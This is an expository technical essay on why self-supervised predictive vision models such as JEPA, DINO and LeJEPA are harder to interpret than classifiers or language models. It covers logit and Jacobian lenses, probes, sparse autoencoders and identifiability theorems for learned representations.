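# Interpreting self-supervised predictive models: why it is harder than with classifiers or language models, and what methods remain

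## What classifiers and language models offer an interpreter, and what other predictive models lack

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes, and how. A network turns its input into lists of numbers, layer after layer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these steps, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Anyone with a copy of the network can print the numbers in its middle layers, but it is hard to find out what they represent. Most of the tools for doing so were developed for image classifiers, which output a score for each of a set of named classes, and language models, which output a score for each word in a vocabulary.

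Models such as I-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, DINOv2 and VideoMAE learn from images or video without labels, by predicting hidden parts or other views of their input. They output vectors (ordered lists of numbers) or pixels. Language models are also self-supervised, since the next word of a text supplies the answer without anyone labeling it, but their output vocabulary is made of words. From here on, "self-supervised predictive model" refers only to models whose output is neither words nor classes.

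These models are probably harder to interpret in some respects. The difference depends on how much an interpretability tool relies on named outputs, and some tools rely on them fairly little.

### Four kinds of model

| Kind of model | What goes in | What comes out | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | An image | A score for each named class | Predicted probabilities and the correct label |
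| Language model | The text so far | A score for each word in a vocabulary | Predicted probabilities and the actual next word |
| Masked autoencoder | The visible patches of an image | Pixel values for the hidden patches | Predicted pixels and true pixels |
| Trained on representations: JEPA | The visible part of an image or video | Vectors for the hidden part | Predicted vectors and vectors from a second encoder |
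| Trained on representations: DINO | Different crops of one image | Scores on thousands of unnamed outputs | One network's scores and those of a slowly changing copy |

The image models in the table are usually vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of layers that use attention to update each token with information from the others. Many versions add a class token to gather information from the whole image. The vectors a model computes from an input are its representation of that input.

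The last layer of a classifier is an output head, which turns the representation into scores. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, write this step as p = softmax(Ex), where x is the final vector of the class token and E is a table of weights with one row per class. Multiplying the two gives one raw score, or logit, for each class. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that add up to one.

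A language model ends in the same way, with words in place of classes. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, mostly English words. In its largest version, the internal vectors have 1,600 entries. The same table converts words into vectors at the input and vectors into word scores at the output.

Masked autoencoders have no output vocabulary. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide a random 75% of an image's patches and pass the rest through an encoder, the part of the model that turns an input into vectors. A smaller decoder then fills in the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixels on the hidden patches. For a colour patch 16 pixels on a side, the output is a list of 768 numbers. Each number can be labelled by colour and position, such as "red value, third row,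 seventh column", and a person can look at the reconstructed picture. But pixels, as He and colleagues note, are at a lower semantic level than words, so a correct shade of red is no evidence that the network has represented a bus.

Experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that the layers nearest an autoencoder's output are a poor place to look for objects. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's vectors correctly labelled 65.5% of images from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, when the decoder was one block deep, and 73.5% when it was eight blocks deep. Their explanation is that an autoencoder's last layers specialise in reconstruction, so a deeper decoder leaves less of that work to the encoder. In a classifier, by contrast, the last layers lead directly to the class label.

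A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of missing input rather than its pixels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced the image version, I-JEPA. A context encoder processes one large visible block of an image, while a target encoder processes the whole image. The training procedure selects the target encoder's vectors for typically four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20% of the image. Any overlap with these blocks is removed from the context block. A predictor network receives the context vectors and the positions of the missing patches, and outputs a vector for each patch. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors. For video, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, use much the same method but with absolute differences instead of squared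 ones.

The training objective gives a fair reason to expect these vectors to contain information about objects and layouts. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, gives the example of a car whose hood is visible and whose wheels are not. The predictor can get the wheels' representation right only if the encoding of the hood carries the information that this is a car, whereas noise in the hood's pixels doesn't help. This argument concerns what training rewards and doesn't establish what any particular model has learned.

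A classifier learns to predict labels that people chose before training, whereas I-JEPA learns to predict the output of another network, and nobody specifies what that output should mean. The other network's weights are a moving average of the context encoder's, so the target for a given patch changes during training. The loss can even fall to zero if both encoders output the same constant vector for every image, a useless solution known as collapse. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) credits the asymmetry between the context and target paths with a central role in preventing it.

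DINO is an awkward and useful case because it is self-supervised but resembles a classifier. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, train a student network to match a teacher network of the same design, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. The two networks receive different crops of the same image. Each ends in a head with 65,536 outputs and a softmax, and the loss is cross-entropy, as in a classifier. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) keeps this objective, adds a second one on masked patches, and trains on 142 million images. Oquab and colleagues call the outputs "prototype scores".

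DINO has the form of a classifier with 65,536 classes, including a softmax and a cross-entropy loss. But nobody chose the classes, and nothing connects an individual output to a word. An interpreter therefore lacks names for the classes, and the form of the loss isn't the reason. Users also normally discard the head after training and keep the vectors underneath it.

### Reading a network through its own output

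A class score is a single number with a known meaning, so an interpreter can use attribution, which divides that number among the parts of the input that produced it. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph (2024) divides a vision transformer's class scores among the image patches and gets a rough outline of the object, even though the network wasn't trained to outline objects. The post calls this method the "dogit lens" because the logit in its example is for a dog class.

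The output head also provides a direction in representation space for each class. The score for "zebra" is the product of the zebra row of E with the vector x, so moving x along that row raises the score. Vilas and colleagues treat each row as the prototype of its class. They applied E to the tokens of individual image patches, although it had not been trained on them. Across seven vision transformers, the correct class scored highest for between 52% and 90% of the patch tokens in the last block. In the simplest of the seven models the figure was 60.7%, and it fell to 0.12% when Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches. A patch evidently gets its class information from the other patches. This also limits how well the scores can locate an object in the image, because background patches in deep layers score highly for its class too.

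The best-known use of the idea is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 multiplies its final vector by the word table to get its predictions. The logit lens takes a vector from a middle layer, say the twelfth of 48, and multiplies it by the same table, as though the network had stopped there. The results are often sensible early guesses. In a sentence that begins "We train GPT-3, an", the top words partway up include "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175" the top word is for a while "million", before later layers settle on a comma. (The correct word was "billion".)

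The logit lens relies on a transformer's vectors staying in one coordinate system from bottom to top. They tend to do so because each layer adds something to the vector it receives. The post points out that another network could perform the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a similar problem in practice. The logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, which the paper attributes to features whose representation shifts between layers. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small linear map for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final output.

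The logit lens can also be applied to image classifiers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) passes the class token from each layer through the classifier's head and records the earliest layer at which the correct class scores highest.

The current version for language models is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It starts from a causal question. If one nudges the vector h at some middle layer, how does the final vector change, at this position in the text and at later ones? To a first approximation the answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts to get one matrix J per layer, and the reading is

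lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the model's word table and "norm" is the usual rescaling before the last step. Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives back the logit lens.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the model's internal vectors with an equal amount of the rugby component, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item in the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

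They also split the model's full internal vector for a concept into the part that a handful of word directions can express and the remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, yet exchanging it worked in 59% of trials, while exchanging the remainder worked in 5%. So the word table gives access to the part of the representation that governs what the model can put into words. Named outputs therefore give interpreters of language models an advantage they lack with JEPAs, but only for a small part of the representation.

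*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an independent public review that Anthropic requested, reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer expects the Jacobian lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. A much smaller replication on GPT-2 failed. The lens recovered the model's own next word less well than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, where its one win was narrow (a rank of about 220 against 221). It also did worse at predicting words further ahead, its supposed strength. That test fitted the matrices on 30 text sequences and later on 150, far fewer than a thousand, and the logit lens works well on GPT-2. The result is weak evidence about models the size of Sonnet, but it suggests that the correction doesn't help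 everywhere.

Half of the Jacobian lens would carry over to a model without words. J consists of derivatives between layers, which any network trainable by gradient descent has. A researcher could already compute the average effect of a middle layer of V-JEPA 2 on its final vectors. But the result would be another vector, and the model has no W to turn it into a list of words.

### How the error signal puts names inside a classifier

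Names at the output affect more than the final reading. They enter the training signal, and through it they shape the layers below.

Take a classifier with logits z, probabilities p = softmax(z), and a label y that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class c. Since that probability is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, the loss is

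L = −z_c + log Σ exp(z_k).

Now differentiate with respect to one logit, z_j. The second term gives exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k), which is just p_j. The first term gives −1 if j is the correct class and 0 otherwise, which is −y_j. Together,

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − y_j.

The label-defined residual is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label. Suppose the classes are dog, wolf and cat, the logits are (2, 1, 0), and the picture shows a dog. The exponentials of the logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the predicted probabilities are about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The label is (1, 0, 0), so the residual is about (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). Each entry corresponds to a named class. The predicted probability was 0.33 too low for dog, 0.24 too high for wolf and 0.09 too high for cat.

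Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction opposite to the derivative, so the next step is to follow the residual backwards. The logits come from z = Ex. For the row of E that belongs to class j, the derivative of the loss is (p_j − y_j)x. The update therefore adds 0.33x to the dog row, subtracts 0.24x from the wolf row and subtracts 0.09x from the cat row, all scaled by the learning rate. For the representation x itself, the derivative is the sum of the rows of E, each weighted by its residual. So the signal that travels down into the earlier layers asks for a change in x of

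0.33 · (dog row) − 0.24 · (wolf row) − 0.09 · (cat row).

The correction is a mixture of named directions, and training repeats the operation for every labelled image. This is how labels shape a classifier's internal directions. It also makes the results of Vilas and colleagues less surprising, since the corrections to every layer are derived from class labels.

Labels push a classifier's internal directions towards the classes, but they do not guarantee that any given direction has a simple name. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, each with its own row of weights in the final layer, and a common size of vision transformer uses vectors with 768 entries. Because there are more class rows than dimensions, one can write almost any direction as a mixture of class rows in many different ways. The signal from the labels also reaches earlier layers only after passing backwards through all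 the layers above them.

The same exercise works for a JEPA whose representations have two entries. Suppose the predictor outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the target encoder outputs (0.5, 0.4). The latent residual, predicted representation minus target representation, is (0.4, −0.3). With I-JEPA's squared distance, the loss is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and its derivative with respect to the prediction is twice the residual, (0.8, −0.6). With V-JEPA 2's absolute differences, the loss is 0.7, and the derivative keeps only the signs, (1, −1). Either way, the update lowers the predictor's first output and raises its second, but these outputs are coordinates that the two networks learned in training, with no meaning assigned in advance.

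This residual drives the weight updates just as the other one does. It flows back through the predictor into the context encoder and shapes every layer on its way, while a stop-gradient keeps it out of the target encoder. If the hidden patch contained a dog, the residual may well carry information about dogs. But none of its entries is labelled "dog", so an interpreter can't start from a named entry and trace it back through the network.

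The other models fall in between. A language model's residual has 50,257 entries, one for each token. Each entry in a masked autoencoder's residual corresponds to a colour at a position. DINO's residual is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, up to a constant factor. This has the same form as p − y, but y is the output of another network, and the entries are identified only by index numbers.

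### Five methods and what each one requires

A probe is a small model trained on another model's frozen representations to predict a chosen property, such as whether an image contains a dog. It requires a dataset labelled with that property but doesn't use the other model's output, so it works as readily on a JEPA as on a classifier. Probes are the standard way to evaluate self-supervised models. A linear probe on the best I-JEPA model reaches 81.1% on ImageNet. Assran and colleagues used a more elaborate four-layer probe on V-JEPA 2 and report 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising motions in video.

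Those scores show that a linear map can recover classes from label-free models, so these models are not entirely unreadable. But a probe alone can't establish whether the model uses the property in its own computation. Vilas and colleagues raise this objection to linear probes on classifiers, and prefer the class table partly because it belongs to the model and requires no extra training. A JEPA has no such table. A four-layer probe may also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

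Attribution is the method most affected when a model has no class or word scores, because it requires a single output number and usually uses one of those scores. A researcher can always compute a number from an output vector, such as its length or its similarity to another vector, and apply attribution as before. But the researcher then has to decide what that number means, and choosing a different one may give a different attribution map.

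A sparse autoencoder rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features, which are entries from a large learned dictionary and possible units of meaning. Training requires only a large stock of representations, without labels or named outputs, so the method is an obvious candidate for JEPAs and DINO. People name the features afterwards by inspecting the inputs that activate each one most strongly or by comparing it with labelled data. The features are not necessarily important, because sparse autoencoders "just target sparsity", according to the review of the Jacobian lens. Users therefore need another filter to find the ones that matter.

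In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal vector from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the copied vector carried information that the model uses. The copying requires no names or labels, but the result is much easier to interpret when the change is "the probability of dog rose by 30 points" than when it is "the output vector moved by 0.5". Joseph includes patching in a toolkit for vision transformers, along with logit attribution.

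Steering changes a representation during a run to alter the model's later computation, usually by adding a multiple of a chosen direction. Again, the operation itself requires neither, but the researcher needs a direction to add. In a language model, the Jacobian lens supplies one for every word in the vocabulary. In a JEPA, the researcher must first obtain one from labelled examples or a sparse autoencoder, and then find a way to tell whether the intervention had the intended effect.

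Of the five methods, only attribution in its usual form depends on a named output, and only probes require labels by definition. Patching and steering can be applied in the same way, but their effects no longer have a convenient readout. The greatest loss is lenses, which have no direct counterpart without a table of words or classes.

### World models that do not work in words

For most of these models' history, people used them to extract image features for other systems, so the gap mattered little. The models are now becoming components that predict and plan. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces the JEPA line from still images through video to robot control. A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, often in response to an action.

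Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the next frame's representation from the current one and the robot's action. Given a picture of the desired result, the system chooses actions whose predicted outcome is close to that picture in representation space. It picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data.

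Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA design, left Meta after twelve years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI, a company that builds world models. AMI reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun argues that large language models will not lead to real intelligence, and that a system has to learn about the physical world much as a child does, largely by watching it. If he is even partly right, more machines will plan as V-JEPA 2 does, without producing any text between camera input and motor command that an engineer could read when a plan goes wrong.

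## What prediction without labels leaves undetermined: the theory of LeJEPA

The latent residual that trains a JEPA is a list of numbers with no assigned meanings. A JEPA's coordinates could still come to match real properties of a scene, such as an object's position or the direction of the light, because these properties help with prediction. Since late 2025 several groups have worked out conditions under which this happens. Much of their work concerns LeJEPA, a version of the architecture simple enough to prove theorems about.

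### How LeJEPA prevents collapse

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, in which every input gets the same vector, from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors vary in only a few of the available directions. The second network and stop-gradient in I-JEPA and DINO prevent collapse in practice, but they don't specify how the vectors should be distributed, so they provide little basis for proving theorems about the vectors.

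LeJEPA removes the second network, the stop-gradient and even the predictor. During training, the encoder processes eight views of each image, two large crops and six small ones. The prediction loss is the average squared distance between each view's vector and the mean vector of the two large crops. Balestriero and LeCun add a penalty called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), which pushes the vectors of different images towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Such a distribution is a round cloud centred on zero, with a variance of one in every direction. The full loss is

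L = (1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · SIGReg,

and they recommend setting λ to 0.05.

Comparing two clouds in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg compares them along one direction at a time. For a batch of 256 images, it picks a random direction and takes its dot product with each image's vector, which gives 256 numbers. If the cloud is a standard Gaussian, these numbers should follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. SIGReg measures the mismatch with the Epps–Pulley test. For a range of values of t, the test averages e^(itu) over the 256 numbers u, where i is the square root of −1, and compares the result with e^(−t²/2), the value for a perfect bell curve. SIGReg does this for about a thousand directions and chooses new ones at every training step. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that matches the bell curve in every direction must be a standard Gaussian. If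 the encoder maps every image to the same point, all 256 numbers are identical and the penalty is large.

Balestriero and LeCun justify the choice of a Gaussian with an argument about probes. They prove that when vectors vary more in some directions than in others, there is always some property that a regularized linear probe estimates with more bias than it would if the spread were even. An even spread minimizes the worst-case bias when nobody knows in advance which properties people will probe for. A linear probe on a large LeJEPA encoder reaches 79% on ImageNet, about two percentage points below the best I-JEPA model.

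### When an encoder recovers the hidden variables

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) treats every observation as generated from a set of hidden variables, z. In a video of a ball, for example, z₁ could be the ball's horizontal position and z₂ its vertical position. An unknown process, here the camera, turns z into an image, and the encoder turns the image into a vector h. The paper's theorem is about how h relates to z.

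It requires the hidden variables to be independent of one another, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Between one view and the next, each variable shrinks slightly towards zero and receives fresh noise:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η.

Here η is Gaussian noise, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views and is the same for every variable. If h has exactly as many entries as there are hidden variables, SIGReg has fully succeeded, and training has found the lowest possible prediction loss, then h = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder has therefore undone the effect of the camera, except that the axes may be rotated or reflected.

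The proof uses the fact that a nonlinear function of a Gaussian variable is harder to predict between views than a linear one. Any function of a Gaussian variable is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on (the Hermite polynomials). Klindt and colleagues show that the part of degree d has a correlation of ρ^d between views. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.729 for the cubic. A coordinate of h with variance one adds 2 − 2 × correlation to the loss, so a purely linear coordinate adds 0.20. A coordinate whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855 and adds 0.29. The loss is therefore lowest when every coordinate is linear. The Gaussian condition also keeps the coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance, which leaves only rotations and reflections.

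A second theorem gives the converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same from view to view, this guarantee holds only when the variables are Gaussian. For other distributions, the best encoder may recover a stretched or bent version of each variable. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, taking some standard lemmas as given.

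### What a rotation changes

Suppose the first coordinate of a representation is the ball's horizontal position and the second its vertical position. The prediction is (0.5, −1.2) and the target is (0.1, −0.9). The differences are 0.4 and −0.3, so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees anticlockwise sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so the prediction becomes (1.2, 0.5) and the target (0.9, 0.1). The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, and the squared error is again 0.25. But the first coordinate is now vertical position with its sign reversed, and the second is horizontal position. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each coordinate would be an equal mixture of the two positions, and the error would still be 0.25. SIGReg can't determine the orientation either, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged. Two training runs could therefore reach the same loss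 with coordinates that mean different things.

This exact freedom to rotate comes from using squared distance. With the absolute differences that V-JEPA 2 uses, the error in the example is 0.7 before the rotation, about 0.57 after 45 degrees, and 0.7 again after 90 degrees. Such a loss singles out some axes, but nothing in it makes them the axes a person would choose.

A classifier's representation can also be rotated without changing its scores, as long as its output table E rotates too, but this makes interpretation much less difficult than it does in LeJEPA. Suppose the dog row of E is (1, 0) and the representation is (0.5, −1.2), which gives a score of 0.5. If training had rotated the representation by 90 degrees to (1.2, 0.5), it would also have rotated the row to (0, 1), and the score would still be 0.5. An interpreter can find the dog direction in either case by looking up the row.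 The word table of a language model works in the same way. LeJEPA has no such table, so an interpreter can't look up its directions after a rotation.

Rotation does, however, preserve distances, angles and lengths, and a linear probe trained on the rotated vectors works equally well. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner whose cost function depends only on such quantities chooses the same actions in the learned space as in the true one. The ambiguity is therefore harmless to a robot that plans this way, and is mainly a problem for anyone who wants to read its state. Even that problem would be small if the theorem held exactly. With 100 hidden variables, a researcher who knew their true values in 100 suitably varied images could solve for Q and then compute the variables for any other image.

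### How closely trained models fit the theorem

Klindt and colleagues generated artificial data by passing Gaussian hidden variables through a nonlinear network, then trained an encoder with a matching architecture on it. With up to 2,048 variables, a linear map from the learned vectors explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the hidden variables. With 4,096 variables, it explained 66% at a batch size of 256 and 99.9% at a batch size of 1,024.

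A simulated robot arm with two joints gave a less encouraging result. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from a Gaussian and rendered the images, a linear map recovered 95% of the variance in the angles. They then used recordings of a trained controller moving the same arm. With frames one step apart, a linear map recovered 71% of the variance in one joint's angle and none in the other's. With frames eight steps apart, the figures were 80% and 78%, but the true angles explained only half of the variance in the learned vectors. Only the movements differed between the two conditions. Most robot recordings contain purposeful movement, so this failure matters more than the success on random poses.

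Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind photographs, so Klindt and colleagues could test only whether linear probes find factors that people have annotated. Averaged over nine factors, probes on LeJEPA reached 67.7%, compared with 65.6% for DINOv2, 58.9% for DINO trained on the same images as LeJEPA, and 55.5% for raw pixels. LeJEPA did best, but it beat raw pixels by only 12 points, whereas recovery on artificial data was nearly perfect.

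The Gaussian condition also fails in practice, as Das and Chaudhari (2026) show in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They confined 64-entry vectors to fewer dimensions and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. With batches of 256, every batch that filled only 48 dimensions passed as Gaussian, and so did 90% of those that filled only 32. Larger batches helped SIGReg detect the unused dimensions, but more random directions didn't. They searched for these cases deliberately, so the results show only that the penalty permits them. But they also measured LeJEPA encoders during training and found that the effective number of dimensions stayed well below the number of entries.

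Das and Chaudhari trace part of the problem to a conflict between SIGReg and the prediction loss. SIGReg pushes the encoder's vectors toward a standard Gaussian, in which a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the vectors for different views of an ambiguous image tend to point in different directions, and the prediction loss is lower if they are short, so training ties length to ambiguity. When Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with a penalty that allows this dependence, their encoder matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through ImageNet. Better encoders may therefore move further from the theorem's assumptions.

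Klindt and colleagues also have a version of the theorem for imperfect training. It bounds the squared recovery error by D + (ε + D)², where D grows with the excess prediction loss and ε measures how far the covariance of the vectors is from that of a standard Gaussian. The bound is useful when D and ε are small. But if vectors with 64 entries fill only 32 dimensions, with a variance of two in each, ε is 8 and the bound is at least 64, which is also the error of an encoder that outputs zero for every image. An uneven spread does let an interpreter line up the axes with the directions of greatest variance, however training rotated the vectors, though those directions needn't match the hidden variables.

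### Which parts of the input the objective favours

The recovery theorem assumes that the vector has room for every hidden variable. A real scene contains more than a vector can hold, so the loss affects what the encoder leaves out. A variable with a correlation of 0.9 between frames adds 0.20 to LeJEPA's prediction loss by the formula above, while one that never changes within a video adds nothing. If only one of them fits, encoding the unchanging one gives a lower prediction loss.

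This preference can be useful. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, analysed the training of JEPAs and masked autoencoders built only from linear layers, in a setting where both learn similar representations. They found that JEPAs favour features with a large regression coefficient, which is the slope of the best line for predicting one view from the other. Suppose the texture of leaves varies greatly between images but has a slope of only 0.1, so a change of one unit in one view shifts the best guess for the other by 0.1. If an object's outline has a slope of 0.9, a JEPA favours the outline, while the coefficient has little influence on an autoencoder. They found that this bias is substantial only when the encoder is deep. This is a plausible reason why JEPAs skip fine detail, but real encoders aren't linear.

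The same preference can also fill a representation with irrelevant information. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained JEPAs on a million short sequences of a single dot moving across a square, giving the predictor each movement as an action. They added a distracting background, either random noise or a photograph, and trained a linear probe to find the dot. The JEPAs represented the dot well when the background changed at every frame but failed when it stayed fixed within each sequence, even with settings tuned separately for each type and level of noise. A model trained to reconstruct the pixels still found the dot with backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot itself.

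Sobal and colleagues explain the failure with the example of an encoder that copies the background noise into its vector. The noise is the same in the next frame, so the prediction error is zero. It differs between sequences, so the vectors vary and the penalties against collapse are also zero. SIGReg would not prevent this, since copied Gaussian noise already has the distribution SIGReg pushes the vectors toward. The encoder therefore has the lowest possible loss even though its vectors contain no information about the dot.

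An appendix to *H-JEPA* (2026) notes that this argument shows only that such an encoder can reach zero loss, not that training prefers it. It gives a stronger version that also does not require Gaussian noise. It adds that predictably moving distractors, such as a clock or a fan, are as much of a problem as still ones. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports the same failure in two predictive architectures that use contrastive training, which pushes apart the vectors of unrelated inputs. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dashboard video might track the clouds instead of the traffic, though they tested only the dot.

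A feature that is itself unpredictable can still be worth representing if it helps to predict other features. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) give the example of a traffic light that changes at random. A ranking of features by predictability would drop the light, because its next colour is unpredictable. But its present colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride, so a model that represents the cyclist predicts better if it also represents the light. Levy and colleagues prove that an ideally trained JEPA learns features as a set, not one by one. Among the sets that fit, it learns the one whose present values carry the most information about the same set's next values.

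Levy and colleagues tested this on collages of small photographs, using a representation with only three entries. A light whose colour was randomly one of two at every step influenced which of two photographs would change next. The more reliable this influence was, the better a probe could read the light's colour from the representation. In another test, four photographs formed two unrelated pairs. When one pair was made more predictable, the representation of the other pair became worse, although nothing about that pair had changed. These systems are tiny and artificial, and most of the results come from three training runs each. They are still a reason for caution when probing larger models, since a feature can disappear from a representation because of an unrelated part of the scene.

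A JEPA must also handle signals that are partly random, like the path of a cyclist in traffic. In *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) prove that predictive training can separate such a signal from nuisance, which is noise that affects one observation and is unrelated to the context used for prediction. With Gaussian predictions and perfect training, the signal is an affine function of the representation, s = Az + b, so the two can differ by stretching and shifting as well as rotation. In simulations with 20 signal variables and 15 nuisance variables, linear recovery was 98 to 99% with two of the four methods they used to prevent collapse, but only 67% and 44% with the other two.

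A background that stays fixed throughout a video is predictable from earlier frames, so it counts as signal under this definition of nuisance. The theorem therefore does not rule out the failure in the dot experiment. When a probe fails to find an object in a JEPA, the representation may not contain it, in which case a better method of reading the representation would not help.

### How actions can separate the variables

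Inferring actions is one remedy for slow distractors. Sobal and colleagues also trained an encoder by having a linear layer predict the action between two consecutive frames from their vectors. This encoder found the dot in every condition, because a fixed background doesn't help predict the action. But in a version with three dots, it captured only what the actions moved and missed other useful information. *H-JEPA* adds a similar term to its prediction loss.

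Actions can also remove the ambiguity of rotation. Suppose a sideways push changes only the ball's horizontal motion and an upward push only its vertical motion. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, each push would change both entries. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea in *I Act Therefore I Am*. Their training objective rewards accurate predictions of the next vector, given the action, and a wide spread of vectors. At its optimum, each entry of the representation depends on exactly one of the variables that drive the system. Each entry may be a stretched version of its variable, so horizontal position might appear cubed. The entries are unlabeled and in arbitrary order, but an interpreter could vary one property of the scene at a time and see which entry responds.

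The theorem has demanding assumptions. Each image must determine the hidden state completely, so the state cannot include the position of a ball hidden behind a box, or a ball's speed if the model sees only a single frame. Random disturbances must affect each variable independently. A state with d variables also requires 2d + 1 actions whose effects differ enough, so 100 variables require 201 actions.

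Liu and colleagues define "enough" precisely. For each of the d variables, they take the first and second derivatives of the log-probability of its next value, which gives 2d numbers. The changes in these numbers from a baseline action to each of 2d other actions form a square matrix, which must be invertible. In their Gaussian version, the second derivative is −1/σ², where σ is the size of the random disturbance. If actions change the variables' mean next values but not σ, half the rows of the matrix are zero and the condition fails. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an arm with the same motor noise under every command, although recovery might still be possible by other means. Mikulasch and Zenke also prove that their method can recover variables one by one when the predicted variance depends on the context.

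Liu and colleagues built a model on this principle, with a predictor that outputs a mean and a variance for each entry. They report that it recovers individual variables better on visual benchmarks and tolerates moderate violations of the assumptions. I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 minimise a plain distance, without a predicted variance or SIGReg, so none of these theorems applies to them directly. V-JEPA 2's robot version uses actions, but Assran and colleagues froze the encoder before introducing them, so the actions could not shape the encoder's representation. LeWorldModel, which learns from pixels with SIGReg and an action-conditioned predictor, is closer to the theory. Its state is also small enough for researchers to edit it and observe the effect.

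## Vision transformers trained with and without labels, compared

Labels should in theory make a network easier to interpret, because they tie directions in its representation to named classes. Several groups have compared the representations of networks trained with and without labels, and those trained with labels are usually easier to interpret. But the gap depends heavily on the test, and labels are probably only part of the cause.

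### Neural collapse

The clearest effect of labels on internal geometry is fairly old news. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making mistakes on their training images. The cross-entropy loss can still fall at that stage, because the predicted probability of the correct class can still rise from, say, 0.99 towards 1. During this phase the vectors just below the output head settled into a simple pattern, which they named neural collapse:

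- The vectors for all training images of a class converge to one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the centre of all the data, become equal in length, with the same angle between every pair. With C classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(C − 1).
- Each class's row in the output table comes to point the same way as the class mean.
- The classifier's decision becomes equivalent to picking the class with the nearest mean.

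With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/2, so the means form an equilateral triangle. With 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so every pair of means is almost perpendicular.

A fully collapsed representation is about as easy to interpret as a representation can be. Averaging the vectors of some dog images gives the dog direction, and the output table gives the same direction. This is partly because the representation keeps so little information. Each vector identifies the class of the image but has lost the dog's pose, the background and the lighting.

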